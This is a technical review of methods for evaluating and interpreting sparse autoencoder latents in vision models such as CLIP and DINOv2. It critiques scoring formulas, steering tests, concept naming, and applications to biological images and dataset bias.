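Mateusz Pach and colleagues introduced the Monosemanticity Score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). The score is high when the images that activate a latent resemble one another. Pach and colleagues checked it in an experiment with people. According to Chiaburu and colleagues, many papers on vision SAEs omit such experiments.

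To compute the score, one passes $n$ images through a separate vision model and takes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ of each pair. Let $t_i$ be the latent's activation on image $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the version that Chiaburu and colleagues use, the score is

$$\text{MS} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} t_i\,t_j\,s_{ij}$$

This version penalises latents that are rarely active. Suppose a latent is fully active on 1% of images, and those images are nearly identical. Only one pair in 10,000 contributes to the sum, so the score is about 0.0001. A latent that is almost fully active on almost every image scores roughly the dataset's average similarity, perhaps 0.3, although it doesn't distinguish between images. Dividing by the sum of the weights $t_i t_j$ instead of the number of pairs would give scores of about 1 and 0.3, which ranks the two latents correctly.

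Chiaburu and colleagues obtained scores between 0.0004 and 0.106, which they contrast with roughly 0.1 to 0.6 in the original study. They point out that their SAEs describe patches, while the earlier ones described whole images. A difference in formula may matter more, because a latent that is inactive on most images cannot reach 0.6 with the version above. The original study presumably normalised its scores differently.

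Even with better weights, the score can miss a concept shared by images that otherwise differ. A latent for the colour blue might respond to birds, cars and swimming pools, which the second vision model would rate as dissimilar. The tennis latent would probably score well because its images resemble one another, but a high score would not show that "sports ball" is the right name for it.

### Predicting a latent from its description

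If a description of a latent is correct, somebody who has only the description should be able to predict where the latent will be active. Steven Bills and colleagues turned this idea into an automatic score for language models in 2023, with one language model writing the description and another making the predictions. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images by adding captions:

1. Train an SAE on patch activations and choose a latent. Find the ten images that activate it most.
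2. Divide each image into a grid of 4 by 4 regions, and have the captioning model LLaVA 1.5 describe the textures, shapes and colours in each region.
3. Give the language model Gemma the captions for five of the ten images, together with the latent's activation in each region on a scale from 0 to 10. Ask it for the common concept.
4. Give Gemma this concept and the captions for ten other images, namely the remaining five top images and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation in all 160 regions.

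The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Gemma wrote that one latent trained on bird photographs responds to green vegetation, and Gemma's predictions for that latent scored 0.76. When the researchers shuffled the captions among regions, the average score for one SAE fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe.

To check the score against human judgement, the team gave the same two tasks to 21 volunteers, 16 of whom wrote usable descriptions. The volunteers saw pictures instead of captions and used a simpler scale from 0 to 2. The two latents tested were for tree branches and water. Gemma did better than the average volunteer on both, with correlations of 0.66 versus 0.51 for branches and 0.88 versus 0.63 for water.

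Across images, Gemma's scores correlated with the volunteers' scores at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The calculation used only 14 images because the latent was inactive everywhere in the other six. A more basic limitation is that each point is an image, so the correlation shows that images that were easy for people were also easy for Gemma. A useful score would have to rank latents the way people do, and an experiment with two latents cannot test that. Branches and water are also unusually easy to describe.

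### Scores that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues then compared the automatic score with six other measures across 27 configurations, combining three types of SAE, three vision models (DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer) and three image collections. They scored 200 of each SAE's 12,288 latents in each configuration. The table averages their results over the nine combinations of model and image collection.

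| Type of SAE | Active latents per patch | $R^2$ | Monosemanticity Score | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | about 6,150 | 0.957 | 0.040 | 0.257 |
| TopK | about 2,450 | 0.944 | 0.022 | 0.079 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 | 0.950 | 0.006 | 0.346 |

All three types of SAE reconstruct the activations almost equally well, but their automatic scores differ by a factor of more than four. Matching pursuit ranks last on the Monosemanticity Score but first on the automatic score. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and none of them included either interpretability score. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough to verify that vision SAEs are interpretable.

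That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment is a weak test of sparse codes. The activations have 384 or 768 dimensions, and the ReLU and TopK codes have several times that many active entries. The ReLU SAEs had half their latents active, probably because the penalty was very small and the encoder centred every latent's scores near zero before discarding the negative ones. Matching pursuit produced the only codes that most researchers would call sparse, and it had the best automatic scores.

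Some of the disagreement also comes from how the measures work. Connectivity, the share of latent pairs that are ever active in the same image, reached its maximum of 1 in 23 of the 27 configurations, so it had almost no variation to correlate with anything. Coherence depends only on the two most similar atoms in the dictionary, so a single duplicate among 12,288 atoms is enough to push it close to 1. Each type of SAE also had its own level of sparsity, so the 27 points mostly compare three types of SAE.

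On bird photographs, SAE latents from DINOv2's final layer had a higher automatic score than the raw entries of that layer's activations (0.35 against 0.28) but a lower Monosemanticity Score (0.050 against 0.060). The penalty on rare activity could explain the lower Monosemanticity Score. In an earlier layer, the automatic scores were equal, but the raw entries' score leaves out 181 of the 200 entries, whose predicted and true activations were all zero.

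For open-world discovery, the choice of which latents to score matters as much as the score. The researchers excluded any latent active in 320 regions or fewer across the dataset, then took the 200 with the highest average activation. This favours broad, common patterns, so a latent for an uncatalogued wing marking would probably never have received a score.

### Matching latents to annotated attributes

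Klotz and colleagues compared latents with existing human labels for images instead of using language models. They used CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. Their SAEs work on whole images, each represented by one vector from CLIP or DINOv2.

Each latent counts as either active or inactive on an image. If $P$ is the share of the latent's active images that have the attribute, and $R$ is the share of images with the attribute on which the latent is active, then

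$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

measures how well they match. $F_1$ gives precision $P$ and recall $R$ equal weight, while $F_{0.5}$ favours precision. Because an SAE may split an attribute among several latents, the team builds a group greedily and counts the group as active when any of its members is.

Suppose 100 birds have striped bellies. Latent A is active on 50 of them and on nothing else. Latent B is active on 40 of the other striped birds and on 10 plain ones. Latent C is active on 90 striped birds and 60 plain ones. Selecting by $F_1$ picks C over A (0.72 against 0.67), but adding more latents cannot remove C's 60 false positives, so the group's $F_1$ cannot exceed 0.77. Selecting by $F_{0.5}$ picks A first (0.83 against 0.64) and then adds B, and the pair reaches an $F_1$ of 0.90. In the experiments, $F_{0.5}$ also tended to give the best groups, and groups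 of up to three latents consistently matched attributes better than single latents did.

As a control, Klotz and colleagues repeated the matching with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The scores fell clearly in both cases. They then applied the same control to three existing measures. The Monosemanticity Score, averaged over all latents, barely changed. A measure that trains a classifier to link latents to labels responded on COCO but not on CUB. A third, which checks whether images keep the same nearest neighbours in the code, gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones. This can happen because random projections preserve distances fairly well, so the measure can't be used as evidence that training has found any concepts.

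An untrained SAE is a weak baseline, however. Klotz and colleagues did not try the stronger, partly random baselines that nearly matched trained SAEs on language models in experiments by Korznikov and colleagues. Their control therefore shows that training helps in vision, but not how much of the benefit comes from learning the right atoms.

They also compared the SAEs with supervised probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the original vectors to recognise each attribute. Every type of SAE scored well below the probes, so the vectors contain information about bird attributes that small groups of latents don't recover. Rarity explains some failures. Very few birds in CUB have purple underparts, and none of the top images for the best-matching group of latents showed them. In other cases the labels were wrong. The top images for "striped breast" did show stripes, but one of those birds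 lacked the label.

### Editing one attribute of a picture

A latent can appear to match "spotted breast" when it actually responds to the kind of tree that spotted birds tend to sit in. To rule this out, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one attribute. For birds, they gave the image-editing model Flux2 a photograph to edit and another showing the attribute to add, such as a spotted breast. For the COCO scenes, they only removed objects, because adding them could produce implausible images, such as a car in a dining room.

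Checks by a classifier and by people left 2,933 bird pairs covering 43 attributes and 2,534 scene pairs covering 79 kinds of object. People inspected every remaining scene pair but only the bird pairs that the classifier had flagged. A blind check suggests that about one in ten of the remaining bird pairs contains an editing error.

The team's measure is the Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore). Let $g_{+}(x)$ be 1 if any latent matched to the added attribute is active on image $x$, and 0 otherwise. Let $g_{-}(x)$ be the same for the removed attribute. With $x$ as the original image, $x'$ as the edited one, and averages over all pairs,

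$$\text{TAPAScore} = \overline{g_{+}(x')-g_{+}(x)} \;-\; \overline{g_{-}(x')-g_{-}(x)}$$

If changing a bird's breast from solid to spotted switches on the "spotted" latents in a net 30% of pairs and switches off the "solid" latents in a net 20%, the score is 0.5. The maximum is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, because the scene edits add nothing. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero on both datasets, so this score separated them from trained SAEs more sharply than the matching score did.

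The edits also affected latents that should have stayed the same. Among attributes that an edit did not touch, the matched group switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but it means that about one in five unrelated bird attributes appears to change. A TopK code makes some of this unavoidable, because a latent can enter the top 32 only by displacing another. But JumpReLU SAEs, which have no fixed limit, had almost the same rate, so competition among latents can't be the main cause. Small unintended changes in the edited pictures may contribute, as may the rule that counts a latent as active however weak its activation.

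### Whether larger dictionaries mean less

Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's bird vectors, the matching score, which measures how well latents coincide with the labels, rose until the dictionary had 2,048 latents, after subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. The TAPAScore, which measures how well latents react to the edits, peaked early and then fell sharply. On the COCO scenes, the TAPAScore also declined in the largest dictionaries for three of the four types of SAE, while the matching score stayed about the same or improved. The team recommends dictionaries of moderate size.

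This recommendation conflicts with common practice, such as the 16,384 latents that Beattie and colleagues used for DINOv3. A large dictionary makes sense for finding a rare trait, since a small one tends to recover only common patterns. A range that stops at 4,096 might also miss the recovery of broad concepts that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg saw in larger dictionaries for text.

The bird results may also reflect a shortage of data. CUB has only about 6,000 training images, and the SAEs learned from one vector per image, so the largest dictionary had more than two latents for every three vectors. Beattie and colleagues, by contrast, had about 6,000 patches for every latent. For two types of SAE, the reconstruction error on new bird images rose as the dictionary grew, which is a sign of overfitting. But overfitting doesn't explain the scene results, because COCO is much larger and its reconstruction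 kept improving while the TAPAScore fell.

Another possible cause is the limit of three latents per attribute. If a larger dictionary divides "spotted breast" among ten latents, three of them will miss many of the edits even if all ten are accurate. In one test that allowed up to 20 latents, only about half of the bird attributes had groups of five or fewer.

The decline also varies with the model and the type of SAE. It was milder on DINOv2, where Matryoshka SAEs had their best TAPAScores for birds at the largest sizes. Two of the peaks in the matching score for CLIP's bird vectors came at 256 and 512 latents, fewer than the vectors have dimensions, so those dictionaries are not overcomplete. A researcher who chose those sizes would give up the main reason for using an SAE. The experiment is a good reason to check large dictionaries with edited images, but it doesn't establish a best size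 for discovery, because it only scores attributes that people had already listed.

### Turning a latent up

The opposite experiment changes the code and observes what the model does. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, using an SAE with 65,536 latents trained on CLIP activations from ImageNet. An automatic method first gave each latent the best-fitting label from a list of 1,197 concepts, and the quality of the fit was the latent's interpretability score. They then showed a plain white image to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures and uses CLIP to process them. They set one latent to a high value, rebuilt CLIP's activations from the code, and asked LLaVA to describe the image in one word. A latent counted as more steerable when LLaVA's answer was closer in meaning to the latent's label.

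| Group | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| Interpretable and steerable | 18.8% |
| Interpretable only | 19.9% |
| Steerable only | 25.0% |
| Neither | 36.3% |

Kulkarni and colleagues emphasise that fewer than one latent in five is both interpretable and steerable. However, they divide latents at the average scores, so the shares show how latents compare with one another, not how many meet an absolute standard. The figures are more informative about how the two scores relate. About 39% of latents are above average in interpretability and 44% in steerability. If the two properties were unrelated, 17% would be above average in both, close to the 18.8% observed. For a version built on DINOv2, the expected share is 18.8% and the observed share is 19.8%. So knowing that a label fits a latent's activity well helps very little in predicting the effect of turning that latent up.

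The test itself may explain part of this weak relation. It activates a latent strongly on every patch of a white image, which is unlike anything CLIP computes for a photograph. It also compares LLaVA's answer with the latent's label, so a latent with a poor label will seem impossible to steer even if its effect is consistent. In one example, the label was "toiletries" and LLaVA answered "kitchen", which could be a failure of the latent, the label or LLaVA.

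The same study measured how many concepts very large dictionaries cover. Of the concepts on the list of 1,197, 96% were assigned as a label to at least one latent. Coverage dropped to 73% and 55% on two longer lists of concepts related to ImageNet, and to 28% on a list of 20,000 common English words. A larger dictionary evidently doesn't guarantee that a given concept has its own latent. These figures probably understate coverage, because each latent gets only one label, so a latent labelled "sofa" doesn't count as a match for "couch".

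As a remedy, Kulkarni and colleagues deleted more than half of the latents, keeping the 30,000 with the best combined scores, and trained additional latents for concepts from a user-supplied list. The average interpretability score rose from 0.154 to 0.244, and steerability, tested with all other latents set to zero, rose from 0.198 to 0.261. The deletion accounts for nearly all of the improvement, since the surviving latents alone scored 0.238 and 0.263. The new latents had better labels but were harder to steer than the survivors. Deletion is also risky for discovery, because a latent can score badly when the list has no word for what it represents, and someone looking for unknown concepts would want to keep such latents.

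### Turning a latent into a picture

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, avoid labels by converting the changed activation back into an image. They multiply latent $k$ by a factor $\gamma$ in the patches where it is most active, and change each of those activations to

$$a' = a + (\gamma-1)\,z_k\,d_k$$

where $d_k$ is the latent's atom. The original activation $a$ stays in the formula, so the part that the dictionary fails to rebuild is preserved. The rest of the vision model then processes the changed activations, and a separate decoder, trained to reconstruct images from such activations, draws the result. For one latent, the top images all showed birds with pale tail feathers, but they also had the pose and the spread of the tail in common. Increasing the latent turned the tail white, which favours colour as its meaning.

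Gu and colleagues tested whether these pictures help by selecting 1,000 latents for each combination of dataset and vision model, and five pairs of images per latent. The two images in a pair were similar overall, but one activated the latent far more strongly. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, had to pick that image using different kinds of evidence. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows its accuracy in per cent for DINOv3, on two sets of bird photographs, one of cars, and ImageNet.

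| Evidence about the latent | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description of the top images | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top images and edited pictures | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top images and images with low activation | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

When shown only top images, the model gave the wrong answer about a third of the time on birds and cars. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that top images leave the meaning of a fine-grained latent uncertain, although people might do better or worse than the language model tested. Adding images that barely activate the latent was the simplest remedy and the most effective, improving accuracy by about six points on birds and cars. Edited pictures added one or two points there and made the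 answers slightly worse on ImageNet. With 5,000 pairs per column, each figure has a standard error of at least 0.6 points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

Describing the images in words also lost some of their information. In a smaller test on NABirds, the model was right 72.9% of the time when it saw all three kinds of image, and 67.1% of the time when it had only a sentence written from them.

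Gu and colleagues also applied the method to latents for the whole image. Their decoder takes only patches as input, so they find the patch latents that most influence the chosen image-level latent and change those together. Increasing one image-level latent, trained on cars, made the headlights taller and brighter in several photographs. The patch latents that influenced a single image-level latent often had quite different meanings, such as a colour, a shape or the presence of an object.

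An edited picture is only good evidence if it contains what the latent responds to. Gu and colleagues tested this by passing the edited pictures back through the vision model and the SAE. The activation rose or fell as intended in 87.0% of cases for image-level latents and 64.4% for patch latents, where chance would give about 50%. Anyone using such pictures could run the same check first and discard the edits that fail.

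## Naming concepts and using them on large models and scientific images

Checking one latent with edited pictures takes effort, and a dictionary can contain tens of thousands of latents. Anyone who wants to use the whole dictionary needs an automatic way to describe each latent in words.

### Names from a word list

*Discover-then-Name* relies on CLIP's training with captioned images. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and training pulled the vector of each picture towards the vector of its caption. An atom learned from CLIP's image vectors lies in the same space, so one can compare it directly with words. If $t(v)$ is the text vector of the word $v$ and $\mathcal{V}$ is the word list, the atom $d_i$ gets the name

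$$\text{name}(d_i) = \underset{v\in\mathcal{V}}{\arg\max}\;\cos\!\left(d_i,\,t(v)\right)$$

The list contains the 20,000 most common English words. The formula always returns one of them, even if no word on the list fits or the atom has no meaning.

In one example, two atoms were both named "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those two phrases to the list gave each atom the right name. Removing "bridge" instead changed the names to "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a famous arch bridge and a famous suspension bridge respectively. The atoms had not changed, but someone who saw only the name "lisbon" would think that CLIP had a concept for the city.

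In a user study of the names, participants saw the top images for a concept and judged whether the images had something recognisable in common and, if so, whether the name fitted. The SAE's concepts scored higher than CLIP's own neurons. Concepts whose atoms were far from any word scored worst, so a low cosine is a useful warning, and the value should appear next to the name. As with the latents that Kulkarni and colleagues deleted, though, a low cosine may only mean that the list has no word for the concept.

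A test on the Waterbirds benchmark gives indirect evidence that the concepts' names are accurate. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the type of bird in the training images but not in the test images. Keeping only the bird-related concepts raised a classifier's accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, and removing them lowered it to 60.8%. These results would be unlikely if the researchers had mistaken background concepts for bird concepts. But the classifier used only five concepts per class, and the benchmark's designers had built in the link between bird type and background.

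### Descriptions written by language models

The word-matching method needs a text encoder that shares an embedding space with the vision model, which DINOv2 doesn't have. A multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, can describe latents from any vision model. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) show GPT-4o a latent's top images with the active regions marked and ask for a short description. This avoids the fixed word list, but the description then depends on the top images, which often fit more than one meaning. Choi and Lim use the descriptions only to help people read the results, so a wrong description cannot affect how their method classifies concepts.

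In a study of insects and spiders, the descriptions are the main product. Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, trained an SAE on DINOv2 activations from BIOSCAN-5M, a large collection of specimen photographs. About 9% of the photographs have a species label. For these, the team counted how often each latent was strongly active, and divided by the total for all latents to get its share $f_s$ in a species and $f_g$ in the genus. They kept a latent for a species if

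$$f_s > \tau, \qquad f_g > \tau, \qquad f_s > f_g$$

where $\tau$ is a small threshold. They then drew boxes around the regions where the latent was active and had the language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B describe the marked part. This produced 80,000 descriptions for 19,000 images.

The aim is to find traits that distinguish a species from its relatives, but the second condition can exclude the best ones. Suppose a spot occurs in only one species, which makes up 5% of the images of its genus, and the spot's latent accounts for 10% of that species' activations. The latent's share of activations across the genus is then about 0.5%. If $\tau$ is 1%, a value the team uses in one example, the rule discards the latent because the other species lack the spot.

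Three experts rated 30 descriptions from each version of the method on a five-point scale. After adjusting for how strict each expert was, Pahuja and colleagues report that the ratings support the descriptions' biological plausibility. If scores typically vary by one point, an average over 30 descriptions is uncertain by about 0.2 points, so the test can detect only fairly large differences between versions.

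A plausible description also may not be distinctive. The paper gives the same description, "Leg: Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented", for two spiders from different genera. An expert could rate it highly for both, but it wouldn't help anyone tell them apart. The latents may have captured finer differences that the language model left out of its descriptions. Marking a region seems to prevent some errors. Without it, the language model described a spider as having a separate head and thorax, but a spider's head and thorax are fused.

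As a further test, the team trained BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for biology, on the descriptions. BioCLIP became better at identifying species in a separate set of photographs taken in the wild. That suggests the descriptions contain useful information, although extra training on specimen images might account for part of the gain.

### What DINOv2 uses for different tasks

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) interpreted DINOv2's concepts by looking at images and altering them. They trained an archetypal SAE on ImageNet with 32,000 atoms, about eight of which are active per token. A token is one of the 261 vectors that DINOv2 computes for an image. Of these, 256 represent patches, one summarises the image, and four are registers, extra vectors that don't correspond to any patch.

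To find out which concepts matter for a task, the team used linear models that predict classes, object outlines or depth from DINOv2's activations. Because these models are linear, the team could calculate exactly how much each concept contributes to each output, as at a classifier's last layer. They then averaged these contributions over all tokens.

Classification used the widest range of concepts, probably in part because it has the most outputs. For segmentation, which assigns each patch to an object, all of the top 50 concepts followed object edges. For depth, the team blurred, filtered and warped images and recorded which concepts changed. Many of the concepts fell into three groups, which responded to perspective lines, shadows, and changes in texture or sharpness. Vision scientists have long known these cues, and DINOv2 uses them even though nobody trained it to estimate depth.

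Hundreds of concepts were active only on the registers and seemed to describe the whole picture, such as its lighting or motion blur. Three others were active across the entire dataset and encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

The most surprising concepts were active everywhere except on the object. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of these "Elsewhere" concepts was among the three most important. Fel and colleagues made 8,000 randomly masked copies of an image and averaged the concept's activation over the copies in which a given region was visible. The activation depended most on the animal, although the concept was active only around it, and the concept disappeared when they removed the animal.

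This experiment shows that heat maps of where a latent is active can mislead. A reader who saw the background highlighted would conclude that the classifier relies on scenery, as the husky classifier relied on snow. Fel and colleagues interpret the concept as a learned negation, "not the object, but the object exists". A simpler possibility is that every patch encodes the presence of a rabbit, since patches in a vision transformer exchange information. With only about eight active atoms per token, more specific atoms for fur or ears could then displace the general one on the rabbit itself, much as a Dalmatian atom can displace the one for dogs. Training SAEs with more active atoms per token would help to test this.

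### Doubts about single directions

Fel and colleagues also used the dictionary to test the linear representation hypothesis, which predicts nearly perpendicular atoms and sparse codes. Many atoms were more alike than random directions would be, and the dictionary was concentrated in relatively few dimensions. Some pairs of atoms, such as those for white and black shirts, pointed in nearly opposite directions. The three position concepts were not sparse at all.

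Some of these patterns may come from the SAE rather than from DINOv2. Archetypal SAEs had a much lower stable rank than ordinary TopK SAEs in the earlier comparison on DINOv2, so a dictionary of this type would look concentrated anyway. Opposite pairs are also common when codes cannot be negative. Fel and colleagues compare their dictionary with random and maximally spread-out directions, but an unconstrained SAE would be a more informative baseline.

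Their evidence from single images doesn't depend on a dictionary. The patches of one image vary along only a few directions and change smoothly across an object, and this remains true after position information is gone. To explain it, the team proposes the Minkowski representation hypothesis:

$$a = \sum_{i\in S} p_i, \qquad p_i \in \mathcal{P}_i$$

Each $\mathcal{P}_i$ is the set of all weighted averages of a small group of landmark vectors, called archetypes, and $S$ is the small set of groups in use. A patch of a rabbit might combine a point near "rabbit" among the animals with one near "brown" among the colours and one near "fluffy" among the textures. This resembles the sum of manifolds that others have proposed for curved concepts. A concept would be an archetype or a region, so it could be strengthened only up to a limit, unlike a concept represented by a direction.

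The theoretical argument is based on attention heads, the transformer components that pass information between patches. Each head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that sum to one. A layer adds the outputs of several heads, which gives a sum of the form above. But the vectors that a head averages depend on the image, while the hypothesis requires the same archetypes for every image. The rest of the layer also adds terms that are not such averages.

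In one experiment, ten archetypes rebuilt an image's tokens more accurately than the SAE did, but the team fitted the archetypes to each image separately, whereas the SAE uses one dictionary for all of ImageNet. In another, a straight line between two tokens quickly left the region where real activations lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. The second result was almost certain, because that path consists of steps between real tokens. Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and acknowledge that other geometries could produce the same patterns. They also prove that, even if the hypothesis is true, the activations of one layer generally don't determine the groups uniquely.

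### Concepts shared by several models

A concept that appears in several models is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE on DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT) that had learned to classify ImageNet. Each model has its own encoder and its own dictionary, but all three share the same 6,144 latents. At each training step, the method picks one model $i$ at random, computes a code $\mathbf{Z}^{(i)}$ from its activations, and uses that code to rebuild the activations of all three:

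$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{3}\left\|\mathbf{A}^{(j)}-\mathbf{Z}^{(i)}\mathbf{D}^{(j)}\right\|_F$$

The loss is low only if a latent stands for much the same thing in every model.

The team used two measures of whether a concept is shared. The first, firing entropy, compares how often a latent is active in each model. If $p_i$ is model $i$'s share of the latent's activations, then

$$\text{FE} = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i\log p_i$$

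The value reaches its maximum of 1 when the three shares are equal. More than 1,000 latents were close to this maximum. Another group had values around 0.6, close to the value of 0.63 for a latent that is equally active in two models and never active in the third.

Firing entropy counts a latent's activations in each model but doesn't check whether they occur on the same patches. A latent that was active on 1,000 patches of birds in one model and 1,000 patches of cars in each of the others would score 1. The second measure, the co-firing proportion, takes the patches where a latent is active in one model and gives the share where it is active in all three. By this stricter measure, the models share a core of concepts but differ on much of the rest. The proportion was 27% for DINOv2, 34% for SigLIP and 33% for the ViT, but it exceeded 50% for roughly the 100 most important latents.

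Thasarathan and colleagues also report that a latent's number of co-firings correlates with its contribution to reconstruction, at 0.63 overall and 0.89 among the latents that co-fire most. Both quantities increase with how often a latent is active, so they would correlate somewhat anyway. The co-firing proportion declines from the most important latents to the less important ones, which is better evidence that important concepts are shared.

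When the team compared the shared dictionary with SAEs trained on each model separately, 23% to 38% of the atoms had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They conclude that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But two ordinary TopK SAEs trained on the same model can also differ considerably, so some of the unmatched atoms may only reflect this instability. The team's baseline of random vectors cannot show how many do, but comparison with a second separately trained SAE could.

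The shared concepts included the colour blue, curves and dog faces, all familiar to people. Some latents were active only in DINOv2, and these responded to converging lines, tilted surfaces and the corners of boxes. These responses are consistent with the depth cues that Fel and colleagues found by a different method. The agreement is encouraging, but the findings are not fully independent because the two papers share two authors and both teams named the concepts by looking at images.

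### Cells under the microscope

A dog's face is easier to recognise than the effect of a disabled gene on a cell. *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues, 2024) studies models trained on microscope images of cells, many of them genetically or chemically altered. The models are masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, so they receive no text or labels. The paper represents each image crop as one vector, averaged over the crop's patches.

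Iterative Codebook Feature Learning (ICFL) replaces the SAE's encoder with a faster version of matching pursuit. It selects the five atoms with the highest scores, calculates the weights that make them best fit the activation, subtracts the result and repeats up to 20 times. Because the weights account for overlap between the selected atoms, selecting fabric and ski trousers together in the worked example would give each its correct weight of 1. Gradient descent then updates the dictionary, and ICFL replaces one atom of any pair that becomes too similar.

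Before learning the dictionary, the team whitened the activations, using images of untreated cells as controls. Untreated cells differ for ordinary reasons, such as their stage in the cell cycle, and a dictionary trained to reduce reconstruction error would use many atoms to represent these differences. Whitening rescales the activations so that untreated cells vary equally in every direction. Suppose untreated cells vary by 10 units in one direction and 0.5 in another, and disabling a gene shifts them by 5 and 1 units respectively. After whitening, the shifts are 0.5 and 2, so the shift that is unusual for untreated cells is now the larger one. The controls are a weak form of supervision, since somebody has to decide which variation is uninteresting.

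Donhauser and colleagues tested the latents against labels from the experiments. A latent's selectivity for a label is the share of images with that label that activate it, minus the share of images with other labels that do. The table also shows how accurately a linear classifier could predict each label from the model's original activations, with every class weighted equally.

| Type of label | Classes | Accuracy from original activations | Latents with selectivity above 0.2 |
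|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 23 | 97.2% | 455 |
| Experimental batch | 272 | 87.8% | 77 |
| Gene silenced with siRNA | 1,138 | 51.6% | 141 |
| Single gene disabled with CRISPR | 5 | 94.6% | 2 |
| Group of related genes disabled with CRISPR | 39 | 32.1% | 37 |

The 77 latents for batches matter for discovery because a biologist could mistake one for an effect of a gene. A batch is a set of cells processed together, and small differences in laboratory conditions affect how the cells look. These latents correspond to real patterns that would probably recur if someone retrained the dictionary. Biologists can check for the mistake when they know which batch each cell came from.

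ICFL reconstructed activations better than a TopK SAE, and its latents were more selective. But after whitening, 8,026 of the SAE's 8,192 latents were almost never active, compared with 341 for ICFL. This left the SAE with about 170 working latents, far fewer than the activation has dimensions, so a better-trained SAE might have done much better. Even so, classifiers trained on the two methods' reconstructions were about equally accurate, and leaving out whitening clearly reduced accuracy, so whitening may have mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

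The latents were nearly as selective for silenced genes as 964 features that experts had designed by hand for the widely used program CellProfiler. The two sets also tended to be selective for the same genes, with a correlation of 0.71. CellProfiler's designers didn't use the model, so the comparison is a useful independent check. This overlap also means that much of what the dictionary found was already measurable.

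The most detailed check involved genes for proteins that help cells stick together. Disabling these genes leaves many cells, but not all, small, round and isolated. An expert classified 124 cells in five selected images as affected or unaffected. In the heat map of a related latent, all 93 affected cells appeared bright and 27 of the 31 unaffected cells appeared dark. Neither the model nor the dictionary had received labels for individual cells, so this is good evidence that the latent tracks the effect.

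Other interpretations are less secure. For a gene involved in the shape of mitochondria, the heat map matched the stain for mitochondria, as expected. For a gene that controls cell size, the heat map was bright where the relevant stain was absent, which the team interprets as a response to missing cells. Comparing heat maps with stains is a weak test of an explanation if both a match and a mismatch can support it.

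### Biases in image collections

Choi and Lim's ConceptScope uses an SAE trained on CLIP's activations for ImageNet to find unintended associations in datasets. For example, about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach, so a classifier may learn to rely on sand to recognize the turtles.

It first separates concepts that define a class from those that merely accompany it. Let $m$ mark the part of image $x$ where a latent is active, and let $P(y\mid x)$ be CLIP's similarity between the image and the class name $y$. Two ratios, averaged over the images of the class, measure how necessary and how sufficient the concept is:

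$$N = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{P(y\mid x\odot(1-m))^{-1}}{P(y\mid x)^{-1}}\right], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{P(y\mid x\odot m)}{P(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The score $N$ is high if hiding the region lowers the similarity, and $S$ is high if the region alone preserves it. A turtle's shell should score well on both, unlike sand. ConceptScope marks a latent as a bias if it scores too low to define the class but has an unusually high average activation.

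This procedure could produce false alarms in two ways. The threshold compares different latents within one class, so a latent that is strong in every class could count as a bias in all of them. The procedure also assumes that a latent represents the region where it is active. An "Elsewhere" latent for turtles would depend on the turtle but be active on the sand. Hiding the sand would barely affect the similarity, so ConceptScope could wrongly report a background bias. Fel and colleagues studied DINOv2, so CLIP may not have such latents.

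Choi and Lim tested ConceptScope on benchmarks with known biases. For each bias, they retrieved ten test images and counted how many contained the right attribute. On NICO++, 73% to 74% of ConceptScope's images did, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method. On Waterbirds and CelebA, ConceptScope scored 100%, as did two earlier methods.

They then report unannotated associations in ImageNet and SUN397, a collection of scenes. Mannequins often appear with necklaces, bridegrooms with East Asian settings, and ice rinks with New York City. The evidence for these consists mainly of example images. The wording also depends on the accuracy of each latent's description, so a latent for tall buildings around an ice rink could easily be labeled "New York City". It would be simple to confirm an association by having people who don't know the claim label the settings in a random sample of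 bridegroom pictures, then counting the labels.

### Whether any of the findings were new

| Study | Main concepts | Already known? | Who checked them, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
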